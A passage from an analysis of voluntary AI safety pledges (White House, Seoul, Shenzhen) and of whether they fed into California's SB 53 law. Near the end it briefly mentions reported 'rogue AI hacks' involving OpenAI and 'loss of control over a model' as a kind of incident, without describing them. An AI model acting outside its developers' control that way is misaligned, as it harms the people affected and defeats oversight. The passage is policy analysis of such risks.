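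Low scores are unsurprising because AI is a young field, while nuclear power has had decades to develop its methods. But a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of what was missing was something another AI company had already promised to do.

The companies did especially badly on a central part of the Seoul promise, that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, which leaves them free to continue without pausing.

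The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A promise that lapses when a competitor behaves badly is of little use in a race, which is when people most need it. Still, the companies' reasoning is understandable, because a careful company that stops alone may lose its customers to a careless one.

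The Seoul text allowed companies to change their approach if they published the reasons, so a company that weakens its framework has not always broken its promise. Under a strict reading, a company that openly lowered its standards would be more compliant than one that never published any.

### How the Shenzhen pledges compare

The table compares the two earlier sets of promises with the AI pledges in the Shenzhen Initiative.

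| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named signatories | 16 companies | 16 companies, later 20 | none |
| Specific act | some, such as rewards for reporting flaws | publish a safety framework | none |
| Deadline | none | French summit, February 2025 | none |
| Way to check | none provided; researchers made their own | anyone can look for the framework, but not see if the company follows it | none |
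| Consequence | bad publicity | bad publicity | none |

The most important problem with the Shenzhen pledges is that no company signed them. Wang and colleagues could score vague promises because they knew which companies had made them, and METR could list the companies that had published nothing. Nobody can run either check on the Shenzhen pledges without named signatories.

The pledge on renewable-powered data centres comes closest to naming a specific act, but a single such data centre anywhere in the region would arguably fulfil it. Even the word "controllable" could have been made specific. For example, a shipping company could promise that its staff can switch off its route-planning AI, and an auditor could quickly test that.

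The audience in Shenzhen was much broader than the small groups of AI companies that signed the earlier promises, and requiring signatures might have kept many companies away. But the organisers could have invited willing companies to sign a more specific pledge alongside the general one.

### Can a promise become law?

Some supporters of voluntary promises value them mainly as preparation for law. Companies can try out a practice before legislators know enough to require it, and legislators can then write what works into law. Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think tank, called the White House commitments "a valuable first step" that must lead to binding rules (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The White House wrote the commitments to last until regulations covered the same issues.

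California's frontier AI law of September 2025, SB 53, is the best evidence for this view. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

Much of what California requires resembles the Seoul promise. Companies must describe their danger thresholds, how they protect unreleased model weights and who inside the company is responsible. In Seoul they promised to explain changes to their approach, and California now gives them 30 days to publish the reasons for any major change to the framework. The state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of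 annual revenue for any company with these duties, and far less for the biggest.

California's legislators wrote that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers reported enough to protect the public. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes much of the law as practices that big companies already claimed to follow. The gaps in the voluntary frameworks gave legislators a reason to act, and the frameworks themselves gave them a model and made it hard for companies to argue that writing one was impossible.

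### What California's law shows about cause

This evidence doesn't prove that the promises caused the law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for recommendations, which SB 53 was meant to follow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The legislators' findings mention neither Seoul nor the White House commitments. AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, so the practice that California copied also predates the Seoul promise, though the promise probably helped to spread it.

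The companies made their 2023 promises to the White House, which expected binding rules to follow. Congress has still passed none, while California, New York and Illinois all have laws on the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The promises alone were clearly not enough to produce a law, because someone also had to want one and win the votes for it. One case can't show whether California would have passed the same law without the promises.

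Promises can also give governments a reason to wait. In May 2024 Computer Weekly asked Britain's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. The department began its reply by saying that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

Existing practice may also have limited what California could demand. To win over opponents, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Audits would have been new to many companies, since seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero even on internal audits. The law still went beyond the Seoul promise, for example by protecting employees who report dangers and requiring companies to report serious incidents.

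*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener thought this was a mistake. The gap was probably a result of the compromises in the final law, which treats loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. In early December, Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks better, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). Bonta was already investigating OpenAI over incidents involving its models, so those incidents may have done more to prompt the bill than any company's promise.

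Turning a promise into law can also weaken it, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to make the framework vaguer. This might explain some of the weaker pledges in 2026, though competition explains them at least as well, and some of the companies gave that as their reason. Legislators could reduce the problem by setting minimum requirements for every framework. California mostly did not do this. Its law tells companies which subjects to cover but lets them choose their own thresholds.

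An APEC government that wanted to turn the Shenzhen pledges into law would find few specifics to copy. Businesses could help by testing a specific commitment first. For example, companies that use AI could promise in writing to publish, before the 2027 summit in Vietnam, a list of the decisions they leave to AI and how a customer can ask a person to review one. A bank could do that without revealing trade secrets, and governments could see how well it worked before requiring it of everyone.
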